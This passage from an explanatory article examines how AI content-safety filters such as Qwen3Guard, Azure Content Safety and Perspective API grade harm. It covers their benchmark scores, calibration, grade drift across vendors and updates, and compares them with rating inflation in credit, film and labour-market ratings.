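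### The average that no single mode reaches

The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, a rival filter. For this average, the team used whichever mode scored higher on each set, which was loose mode for ToxicChat and OpenAI's set and strict mode for the other five.

| | Average F1 on English prompts |
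|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, better mode for each test set | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, always loose | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, always strict | 86.2 |

With either mode held fixed, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind PolyGuard. The Qwen team openly states that it tested Qwen3Guard in both modes on each test set and used the results to decide which mode counted, while PolyGuard had only one result per set. This method has some merit, because a deployer usually knows whether their own policy is strict or permissive and can pick the mode to match. But they have to choose a mode for new traffic without knowing the correct labels in advance.

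The choice of mode makes much less difference on English replies. Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 in strict mode alone and 83.9 with the better mode for each test set. The best rival scores 79.9, so Qwen3Guard leads either way.

Choosing the best cutoff for each test set is an older practice. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a filter from Meta and compared it with Microsoft's. Microsoft's filter returned a severity number rather than a probability, so the researchers tried cutoffs from 1 to 6 and kept the best one for each dataset. This helped the competitor, but its results still depended on cutoffs chosen using the test labels.

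One step of loosening can remove much more protection in other languages than an average over English test sets suggests. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, switching the same version of Qwen3Guard from strict to loose lowered F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English. In Arabic it fell from 88.4 to 43.5, and across a group of 30 other languages the average fell from 83.9 to 43.9. Loosening can't add false positives, so these drops come from harmful prompts that the filter no longer catches. A deployer who tested loose mode only in English could badly underestimate how many harmful prompts the filter misses in other languages.

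### Commercial filters at different settings

Published tests of commercial filters usually run each product at one setting, but *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, tested every sensitivity level of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor. Higher sensitivity caught more attacks and blocked more harmless prompts. Even the lowest level stopped most of the attacks, which came from an automated testing tool. This suggests that loosening a filter by one step may only slightly reduce protection against well-known attacks, but it is little evidence about harmful requests in ordinary language.

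The most detailed results for individual levels come from a different kind of product, AutoMod, which streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch use to filter their viewers' chat. AutoMod has five levels. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it on about 6,000 examples of implicit hate, which works through stereotypes and insinuation. They also tested harmless sentences that use sensitive words in an educational or empowering way, but only at two of the levels.

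| AutoMod level | Implicit hate caught | Harmless sentences with sensitive words flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.18% | Not tested |
| Less | 5.31% | Not tested |
| Some | 6.31% | 89.5% |
| More | 6.40% | Not tested |
| Maximum | 6.42% | 98.5% |

Loosening AutoMod by two steps, from "maximum" to "some", let through only about one more hateful message in a thousand and spared 9 percent of the harmless sentences from being blocked. The increase in missed hate was small because even the strictest level caught very little of the hate in this material. When Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, it caught all of them. AutoMod apparently relies on slurs, so changing the cutoff can't do much to catch hateful messages without them. The five levels could differ more on hate with slurs, which this comparison left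 out.

Protection can differ much more between products than between adjacent settings of one product. In early 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three unnamed cloud platforms with every filter at its strictest setting. The test, reported in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, used 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before and 1,000 harmless prompts.

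| Prompt filter at its strictest setting | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

A deployer on Platform 1 who finds 53 percent too low can't tighten the filter any further. A deployer on Platform 3 could probably loosen the filter and lose little protection, since Platform 2 blocked almost as many attacks with far fewer mistakes. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. But the study didn't test looser settings, so we don't know how many of these a filter one step looser would have allowed.

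Default settings vary widely too. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) tested four vendors' filters at or near their defaults on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, mostly about security attacks. The last column of the table shows what precision would be if 1 percent of prompts were harmful and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

| Vendor | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test (37% harmful) | Precision at 1% harmful |
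|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 32.7% | 6.9% | 74% | 5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 63.8% | 10.9% | 78% | 6% |
| Cisco | 84.3% | 8.9% | 85% | 9% |
| Google | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76% | 5% |

The AWS filter had the lowest recall in this test, but Wavestone ranked it best of nine products at blocking malicious prompts. Wavestone also found that Microsoft's filter never blocked a legitimate prompt, while Sendín measured a false-positive rate of 10.9 percent with Microsoft's separate attack detector also switched on. The language, prompts and configuration all differed, so each result could be right for its own conditions. *RealHarm* tested commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perspective on documented failures of AI products. The services made few false detections but caught only 10 to 50 percent of unsafe conversations.

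Results vary even within one industry. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test dataset unrelated to the PolyGuard filter, includes harmless requests related to the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Amazon's filter wrongly flagged 2 to 31 percent of them, depending on the type of risk. A broker and a bank with the same setting could therefore see very different numbers of wrong blocks.

Since none of these results transfers reliably to a new product, Microsoft's *Transparency Note* tells deployers to adjust the level and test on their own data until the balance of errors suits them. It suggests starting with 50 examples per category. Of 50 harmful requests, the imaginary filter would catch about 35 at "medium and above" and 15 at "high only", so even this small test would show the loss of protection that the dashboard doesn't. Of 50 harmless requests, it would wrongly block about three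 at the first setting and probably none at the second, too few to measure the false-positive rate at either.

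## Does a grade mean the same thing across filters and over time?

A test on a deployer's own traffic measures one version of one filter. After an update or a change of vendor, the result is still useful only if the grades mean the same thing as before, and often they don't. Two filters can grade quite different content as "medium". A single filter can also show grade drift, which is a change in the content that gets a particular grade while the grade's name stays the same.

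### Same messages, opposite mistakes

In *Safety-Flag*, Yibo Hu (2026) compared the mistakes ten AI systems made on the same messages. About 200 messages came from each of seven existing safety tests, and roughly half of all the messages were harmful. Six systems were general-purpose models instructed to decide whether to flag each message, and four were dedicated filters. The table leaves out one general-purpose model that Hu did not rank.

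| System | Type | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General-purpose | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | General-purpose | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General-purpose | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General-purpose | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B | Dedicated filter | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Dedicated filter | 13.1% | 10.9% |
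| Llama Guard 3 8B | Dedicated filter | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Dedicated filter | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85 percent of harmless messages, and OLMo-2-7B misses 54 percent of harmful ones. OLMo let through the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Llama flagged a message from someone who had found coming out to their parents hard but freeing.

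An "unsafe" label is therefore much more reliable from some systems than from others. If half of all messages are harmful, only about 52 percent of the messages that Llama-3.1-8B flags are harmful, compared with 93 percent of those that ShieldGemma flags.

The dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 33 percent on the six tests run on both groups. (Hu did not run the filters on the seventh, a test of everyday moral judgments.) But ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful messages. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses come from its narrower definition of "unsafe". WildGuard and Aegis have the best balance of errors, but their scores are probably inflated because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the tests.

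All the systems in the table are small, and stronger models may differ less. Hu tested two newer OpenAI models for reference. GPT-4.1 mini had a false-positive rate of 6 percent and a miss rate of 25 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini had a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a miss rate of 19 percent.

Even the layout of the instructions can change how strict a general-purpose model is. Hu's instructions offered two answers, (A) to flag and (B) not to flag. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false-positive rate on the moral judgments rose from 3 to 73 percent and its miss rate fell from 80 to 2 percent. The swap reversed whether a model mainly over-flagged or under-flagged in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and test that Hu checked, while rewording the policy did so in only one. A deployer who builds a filter from a general-purpose model can therefore turn it from very loose to very strict without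 changing the model or the policy.

### What does 90 percent confidence mean?

Probability grades depend on a filter's confidence, so they mean the same thing in two filters only if both are calibrated. When a calibrated filter gives verdicts with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent of those verdicts are right. To measure how far a filter falls short of this, researchers sort its verdicts into bands of similar confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each band with its accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each band:

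ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of verdicts in band m and N is the total. Suppose a filter gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 95 percent, of which 80 percent are right, and 200 verdicts with an average confidence of 65 percent, of which 60 percent are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine filters on twelve test sets. The lowest average error for any filter was 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on replies, and the paper notes that researchers usually consider anything above 10 poor. Most of the filters were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with at least 90 percent confidence. The error also varied widely between test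 sets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9 points on OpenAI's moderation set and 68 on the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

A filter can classify well and still give misleading confidence scores. On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 percent but an ECE of 34.9 points. Liu and colleagues left out commercial services because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities, so we can't infer from these figures how well Amazon's or Google's grades are calibrated.

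Two years later, Hu found the same overconfidence in all six general-purpose models, with calibration errors of 13 to 37 points. The dedicated filters had smaller errors, of 8 to 18 points. But a model can have a low calibration error and still be a lenient filter. OLMo had the lowest error of the five ranked models but missed more than half of the harmful messages.

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which pulls every score towards 50 percent. If p is the filter's stated probability that a message is harmful, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

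ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

where T, the temperature, is one number that researchers fit on labelled examples. For Gemma-2-9B, T was about 6.2, which turns a stated 99 percent into 68 percent. This reduced Gemma's calibration error from 17 points to 4, and across the six models the error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict, because every score stays on the same side of 50 percent. It also keeps messages in the same order, so it can't help a deployer choose which ones to send to human reviewers. When the less confident half of the messages went to reviewers, the error rate on the rest fell from 17 to 8 percent for Gemma but only from 32 to 25 percent for OLMo. Scaling wouldn't change either result.

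However, scaling changes what gets blocked if the cutoff isn't 50 percent and doesn't move with the scores. Suppose a deployer uses Gemma as a filter and blocks at 80 percent. After scaling, they would need a cutoff of about 56 percent to block the same messages. If they left it at 80 percent, the filter would block only messages that originally scored above 99.98 percent. A vendor that improves calibration but keeps its old grade boundaries can therefore make every setting much looser.

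Calibration also depends on the base rate. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Jigsaw unit adjusted the scores of Perspective API, its free service for rating how toxic a text is, to a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose that 90 percent of the texts scoring 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 percent of a website's comments are toxic and nothing else differs, the odds fall to 9 to 99, so a comment with the same score has about an 8 percent chance of being toxic.

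### One Azure score, several grades

A grade can also change meaning between two pieces of software that use the same classifier. The software company WSO2 makes a gateway that passes messages between applications and AI models and can check them with Microsoft's Azure filter. WSO2 documents this feature in two guides, *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* for the web interface and *Azure Content Safety* for configuration in code. The two guides convert Microsoft's severity levels of 0 to 7 into grades differently.

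| Severity level | Microsoft | WSO2 web guide | WSO2 code guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Low |
| 2 | Low | Low | Low |
| 3 | Low | Low | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | Medium | Medium | High |
| 6 | High | High | High |
| 7 | High | High | Maximum |

In both guides, the gateway blocks content at or above the cutoff, so a given number blocks the same text whichever guide the deployer reads. Only the description changes:

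| Cutoff | Levels blocked | Grades blocked, by the web guide | Grades blocked, by the code guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 7 | All medium and high | Half of medium, all high and maximum |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | Half of medium, all high | All high and maximum |

The code guide starts the low, medium and high grades one level lower than Microsoft does, so a deployer who relies on it will choose a stricter filter than they would with Microsoft's definitions. To block "medium and above", they would set the cutoff to 3. Microsoft's example of self-harm content at level 3 is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A cutoff of 3 blocks that message, which Azure's own default lets through. The web guide's default cutoff for self-harm is also 3, even though its table grades level 3 as low.

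According to the code guide, deployers often choose a cutoff of 1 or 2 for self-harm. A cutoff of 1 would also block a warning about the signs of an eating disorder, which Microsoft gives as an example of content it grades as safe.

The output format also affects what a cutoff blocks. If Microsoft's text filter merges neighbouring levels, it returns level 5 content as a 4, so a cutoff of 5 no longer blocks it. The image filter returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6.

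Microsoft doesn't describe the levels consistently across its own products either. Its guide to the AI models built into Windows contradicts itself about level 3, stating that the "medium" setting returns content at levels 0 to 3 but also that the system currently blocks level 3 and above. Azure grades levels 0 to 3 as safe and low, so the "medium" setting doesn't return what Azure grades as medium. It appears to, because developers choose the setting through a property whose name refers to the maximum allowed severity.

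### When the vendor updates the filter

A vendor can cause drift just by improving its classifier, even if no one gains from the drift. OpenAI's guide to its moderation classifier, *Moderation*, says that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that cutoffs deployers set on its scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide's sample code requests the "latest" version, so a developer who copies it will probably get upgrades automatically.

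In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". In June 2026, OpenAI still listed the September 2024 version as its moderation model, so the promise had probably not yet been tested.

Google ties each filter version to a model version. It doesn't update the adjustable filter for a Gemini model it has already released, but may change it for a future one. Deployers therefore keep the same filter while they stay on the same model, but can't keep it when they upgrade. If the filter blocks fewer replies after an upgrade, it is hard to tell whether the new model writes safer replies or the new filter grades them more leniently.

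Suppose that, in the two-curve model from the previous section, the vendor moves the boundary between low and medium from 1.5 to 2.0, and the deployer keeps blocking at "medium and above". Recall falls from 69 to 50 percent, which is 1 − Φ(2.0 − 2), and the false-positive rate falls from 6.7 to 2.3 percent.

| Per million requests, 1% harmful | Boundary at 1.5 | Boundary at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that pass | 3,085 | 5,000 |
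| Harmless requests blocked | 66,139 | 22,523 |
| Precision | 9% | 18% |

Another 1,915 harmful requests now pass the filter, although the deployer hasn't changed the setting. The result looks like an improvement on the dashboard, as it does when a deployer loosens the filter deliberately.

### What happened to Perspective's scores?

The best measurement of drift in a real classifier comes from Perspective API. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web used to test whether language models produce toxic text. The sentences had originally been scored with Perspective by September 2020, and 25,000 were selected from each quarter of the scale.

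| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

If these four ranges were a safety filter's grades, a deployer using the loosest setting, which blocks only the top grade, would have blocked 79 percent fewer of these sentences in 2023 than in 2020. The drop would have been about 50 percent if the deployer blocked the top two grades and about 32 percent if the deployer blocked the top three.

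The set also splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the filter loosened on ordinary text. The creators picked the sentences by their old scores, so the top range held unusually many sentences that the 2020 version had rated too high. Any retrained version would probably have given many of those lower scores, even if it were no more lenient on average. The new scores may also be more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained the classifier partly to correct weaknesses and biases. But in either case, a deployer with a fixed cutoff would have seen the amount blocked change.

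The drift also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had used Perspective to score text from 37 models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in April 2023, only about six months after HELM began, and the share rated toxic changed for 13 of the models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place.

Deployers and researchers could not easily have predicted this. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all, and Hartmann and colleagues note that it offered no way to keep using an older version. Jigsaw will run Perspective only until December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

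Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A deployer who moves from Perspective to a new filter could run the new filter on some of these texts and find the cutoff that blocks a similar share to the old one. The two filters may still block different texts, because they may rank them in a different order. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score new text with it.

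### How Qwen3Guard got its middle grade

Grades also depend on the labels the classifier learned from, which don't always follow the published definition. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's instructions to annotators required only one of these two conditions. A rude comment that would drive nobody away could therefore be labeled toxic in the training data without meeting the published definition.

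Qwen3Guard's "controversial" grade has a similar gap between definition and labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which people might disagree between applications. Examples were scarce, so the Qwen team produced the labels automatically from a training set of more than 1.19 million items:

1. The team split the training data into two halves.
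2. On each half, it trained two models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model was stricter than the other.
3. Each pair of models then labelled the half on which it had not trained.
4. Where the two models disagreed, the item became "controversial".

The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct errors in the labels.

How much content is graded "controversial" depends on how far apart the team set the two mixes. With more extreme mixes, the models would probably disagree more often, and some content previously graded safe or unsafe would become "controversial", even though the grade's written definition hadn't changed. Disagreement between models also doesn't always mean that people would disagree, since two models might differ on a badly worded request that every human reader would find harmless.

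The method is based on an earlier finding by the Qwen team. A model trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones was more permissive than a model trained on equal numbers, and labeled some borderline items safe instead of unsafe. A vendor can therefore loosen its filter by accident, for example by adding many harmless conversations to the training data to reduce false positives.

The report's description of the two models seems to contradict this finding. It says the strict model was trained with extra safe examples and the loose model with extra unsafe examples, but extra safe examples should produce the loose model if the team's finding is right. The most likely explanation is that the report swapped the two descriptions. This wouldn't affect the labels, since an item is controversial whenever the models disagree, whichever one is called strict. But a developer who followed the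 description to build a stricter filter would probably get a looser one.

### What human raters compare with

People label at least some of the examples behind most filters, and their judgments also depend on the mix of examples they see. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed an influential account of this in 1965, called range-frequency theory. When people sort items into categories, they consider where an item lies between the lowest and highest they have seen, and also what share of the items rank below it. In a simple form that weights the two equally,

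J = ½ × R + ½ × F

where J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1, R is the item's position in the range and F is the share of items below it.

Suppose raters see messages whose severity runs from 0 to 10, and one message has a severity of 4, so R is 0.4. If most of the other messages are mild and 80 percent rank below it, J is 0.6. If most are severe and only 20 percent rank below it, J is 0.3. With four grades of equal width, the same message would be graded medium among the mild messages and low among the severe ones.

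In experiments of this type, people typically rate something simple, such as the size of squares, while the experimenter varies how many large and small ones they see. People rate the same square as larger when most of the others are small.

Levari and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the mix changes during the task. In the first of seven studies, they showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for one group and kept the mix constant for the other. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue.

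*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, which reports these studies, describes the same effect with faces and research proposals as with colours. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it, and neither did paying them to resist it.

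Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people examine images of blood cells, notes that observers are usually less willing to report rare targets, so they miss more of them. The direction of the effect can depend on feedback. Observers who are told after each answer whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a target, while those who get no feedback tend to widen their definition of one. People who label borderline messages often have no agreed answer to learn from, so widening seems more likely for them, but none of these experiments used safety labels.

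If safety raters do behave this way, a filter could become stricter because it works well. Suppose a vendor retrains its filter on messages that got past the previous version. As the filter improves, fewer of these messages are harmful, so raters may start to label milder ones as harmful, and the next version learns to block them. The larger share of safe examples could instead make the filter less strict, as it did for the Qwen team, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

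The way vendors choose examples makes it hard to keep the mix steady. OpenAI trains its moderation classifier partly through active learning, in which developers choose which examples to label based on which should improve the classifier most, often those that are hardest to classify. Those examples change with each version of the classifier, so raters may apply the same written policy to a different mix each time. To check whether raters' standards have shifted, a vendor could include the same old messages in every batch and compare their labels.

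## Do rating scales inflate when someone gains from it?

Grades can drift without anyone intending it. A rating scale may also inflate when someone gains from milder grades, meaning that more items receive the favourable grade although they haven't improved. The favourable grade is AAA for a bond and "safe" for a message passing through a safety filter.

Favourable grades can rise because of inflation or because the items got better. Researchers have two main ways to tell which. They can check whether a second measure that people have little reason to distort, such as the bond default rate, improved as much as the grades did. Or they can regrade the same items later, as Pozzobon and colleagues did with Perspective. The items stay the same, so any change in their grades must come from the grader.

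### Why five stars became normal

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market where employers hire remote workers, such as programmers, and then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent.

To find out whether the work had improved, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote alongside the stars. They trained a model on comments from a short early period to predict the stars from the text, then ran it on later comments. This gave the rating each later comment would have earned by the early standard. If s is the rating an employer gave and ŝ is the predicted one, then

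inflation = average of s − average of ŝ

Suppose the average rating rises from 3.7 to 4.7, and the model predicts an average of 4.1 from the later comments. Greater satisfaction then explains 0.4 of the rise, and the other 0.6 is inflation. These figures are invented, but in the real data inflation made up more than half of the rise over six years. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), another version of the study, puts the share at 35 to 45 percent or more. Both estimates could be too low, since employers may also have started writing kinder comments about the same work.

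A simpler check, without a model, is to compare the stars given by employers who described the work in the same way. Those who called it "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The likely cause is that people dislike giving low scores. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for feedback that workers would never see. About 15 percent said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4 percent publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who said they would definitely not, 28 percent publicly gave four stars or more.

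This reluctance explains why scores are high. Filippas and colleagues argue that scores keep rising because the reluctance grows. Once most workers have five stars, a four hurts a worker more than it used to, so fewer employers are willing to give one, which makes a four even more damaging.

The platform then made a change that tested this explanation. It began publishing each worker's average private score, in batches, so that workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but their scores now affected the worker's prospects. The scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Employers apparently didn't want to hurt a worker's career, even when the worker wouldn't know which employer was responsible.

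Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) report rising ratings in five online marketplaces. The 2020 study separated inflation from satisfaction only in the labour market, so some of the rise elsewhere may be real improvement.

### Who pays for a credit rating?

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for default. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating. Rating agencies used to charge investors instead. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the switch in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings for free. In 2008, the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425 percent for most transactions, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

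*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the conflicts of interest in this market. An agency can understate risk to attract business, and an issuer can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings. The damage is worse if some investors take the published ratings at face value.

Shopping around can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose that agencies make independent errors, and that each has a 30 percent chance of giving a certain borderline bond AAA. An issuer who consults n agencies and publishes only the best rating gets AAA with probability

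P = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 30 percent for one agency, 51 percent for two and 66 percent for three. In the 2009 version of their paper, Bolton and colleagues conclude that because of shopping, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly with the same rating policy. Their remedy is to make issuers pay before they learn the rating and to make agencies disclose every rating they produce.

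Strong evidence that an agency inflated its own ratings comes from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds divided into slices, and the slice with first claim on the repayments usually gets a AAA rating. Investors pay more for AAA, so the issuer wants that slice to be large. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) analysed 916 CDOs and found that a top agency frequently allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model implied. The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs that had the smallest AAA slices under the model. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments were not simply sound judgment about risks the model handled badly.

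Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition among rating agencies lowers standards for ordinary corporate bonds. They examined what happened to ratings from the two established agencies, S&P and Moody's, as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Fitch grew quickly in some industries and slowly in others. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

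Those ratings rose with Fitch's share. When the share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), roughly one company in five had a rating one step better. The estimate was one in nine after Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its finances. The ratings also predicted default less well when Fitch's share was higher. In one analysis, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

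Shopping can't explain this result, because S&P and Moody's rate essentially all publicly issued taxable corporate bonds in the US, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, and competition shrinks those profits.

Researchers disagree about whether competition inflates ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the effect of Fitch's growth and weighs this explanation against the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings. Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study that found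 insurers' ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market.

### More violence at the same film rating

The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the trade association of the big film studios, rates films by the age groups they suit. A studio gains from a milder rating because more people can see the film.

The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004) describes a study by Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, who compared MPAA ratings from 1992 to 2003 with descriptions of the same films from two independent guides. Over that period, films with the same rating came to contain more objectionable material. Violence increased in PG and PG-13 films, profanity in PG-13 and R films, and sexual content in all three ratings.

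The study covered 1,906 films, according to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. Jack Valenti, who developed the rating system, is quoted there calling the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards stay the same from one decade to the next. His objection is fair if ratings are meant to reflect what parents find acceptable today, but a parent who relies on memories of what PG-13 used to allow would still be misled. A vendor whose filter grades harm as "mild" or "moderate" faces the same problem, because it often can't keep the grades in line with both changing opinion and a fixed set of examples.

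A longer study, *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, examined 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found that ratings became more lenient about violence but not about sex, and that films that would once have been rated R increasingly got PG-13. If people had become more relaxed about everything, ratings should have loosened for both.

Money may be a reason for the difference. Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R films the MPAA flagged only for violence had higher revenues than other PG-13 and R films. However, by a rough measure of profit, R-rated films did better when the MPAA flagged them only for sex and profanity. Neither result shows that studios' earnings influenced the people who assigned the ratings, so the film studies are better evidence that the scale changed than of why it changed.

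### When a vendor fears blame

Incentives can also make grades more severe. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks it against a list of dangerous combinations and shows an alert if it finds a match. Vendors typically divide these alerts into severity tiers, much like a safety filter's grades.

Ridgely and Greenberg explain in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that vendors' lawyers warn them they could be sued if their list omits an interaction. The vendors therefore include far too many interactions, and their contracts often stop hospitals from changing the severity levels. There is almost no case law on the subject, so fear of lawsuits has been enough to cause this. The argument is mainly about lists that are too long, and doesn't show that vendors deliberately put individual interactions in too high a tier.

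Even the top tier can contain many alerts that doctors don't need. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases, which suggests most overrides were reasonable. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of the alerts.

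Hospitals with too many alerts sometimes silence a whole tier, which is the same as raising a filter's cutoff by one grade. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did this in March 2016 with the mildest of its three tiers. Interaction alerts fell by half, but doctors' acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 percent.

Doctors may pay more attention to alerts if the software treats the severity tiers differently. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) covered 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same checking service. One hospital displayed alerts differently by severity and made the most severe ones impossible to override, while the other displayed them all the same way.

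| Alerts that doctors accepted | With distinct tiers | Without distinct tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100 percent figure shows only that the block worked. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors at the first hospital accepted nearly three times as many. Nobody assigned the two designs at random, though, so the hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

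### Two pressures on a filter vendor

A company that sells a safety filter could face both pressures. It competes for deployers, who hear more about wrong blocks than about misses, so it has a reason to grade leniently. If it raises the grade boundaries slightly, complaints will fall, even though the settings keep the same names.

The same vendor may worry about a lawsuit or news story over a dangerous reply that its filter graded as low risk, which gives it a reason to grade harshly. If the filter grades borderline content as medium or high risk and a deployer allows that content through, the vendor can say it gave a warning.

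Harsh grading can lead to a looser filter. In the earlier two-curve example, medium begins at 1.5 and high at 2.5. Suppose the vendor lowers every boundary by half a point, and the deployer is willing to block up to 10 percent of harmless requests. "Medium and above" now blocks 15.9 percent of them, so the deployer switches to "high only", and blocking starts at 2.0 instead of 1.5.

| Per million requests, 1% harmful | Blocking starts at | Recall | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked |
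|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grades, "medium and above" | 1.5 | 69% | 3,085 | 66,139 |
| Harsher grades, "medium and above" | 1.0 | 84% | 1,587 | 157,069 |
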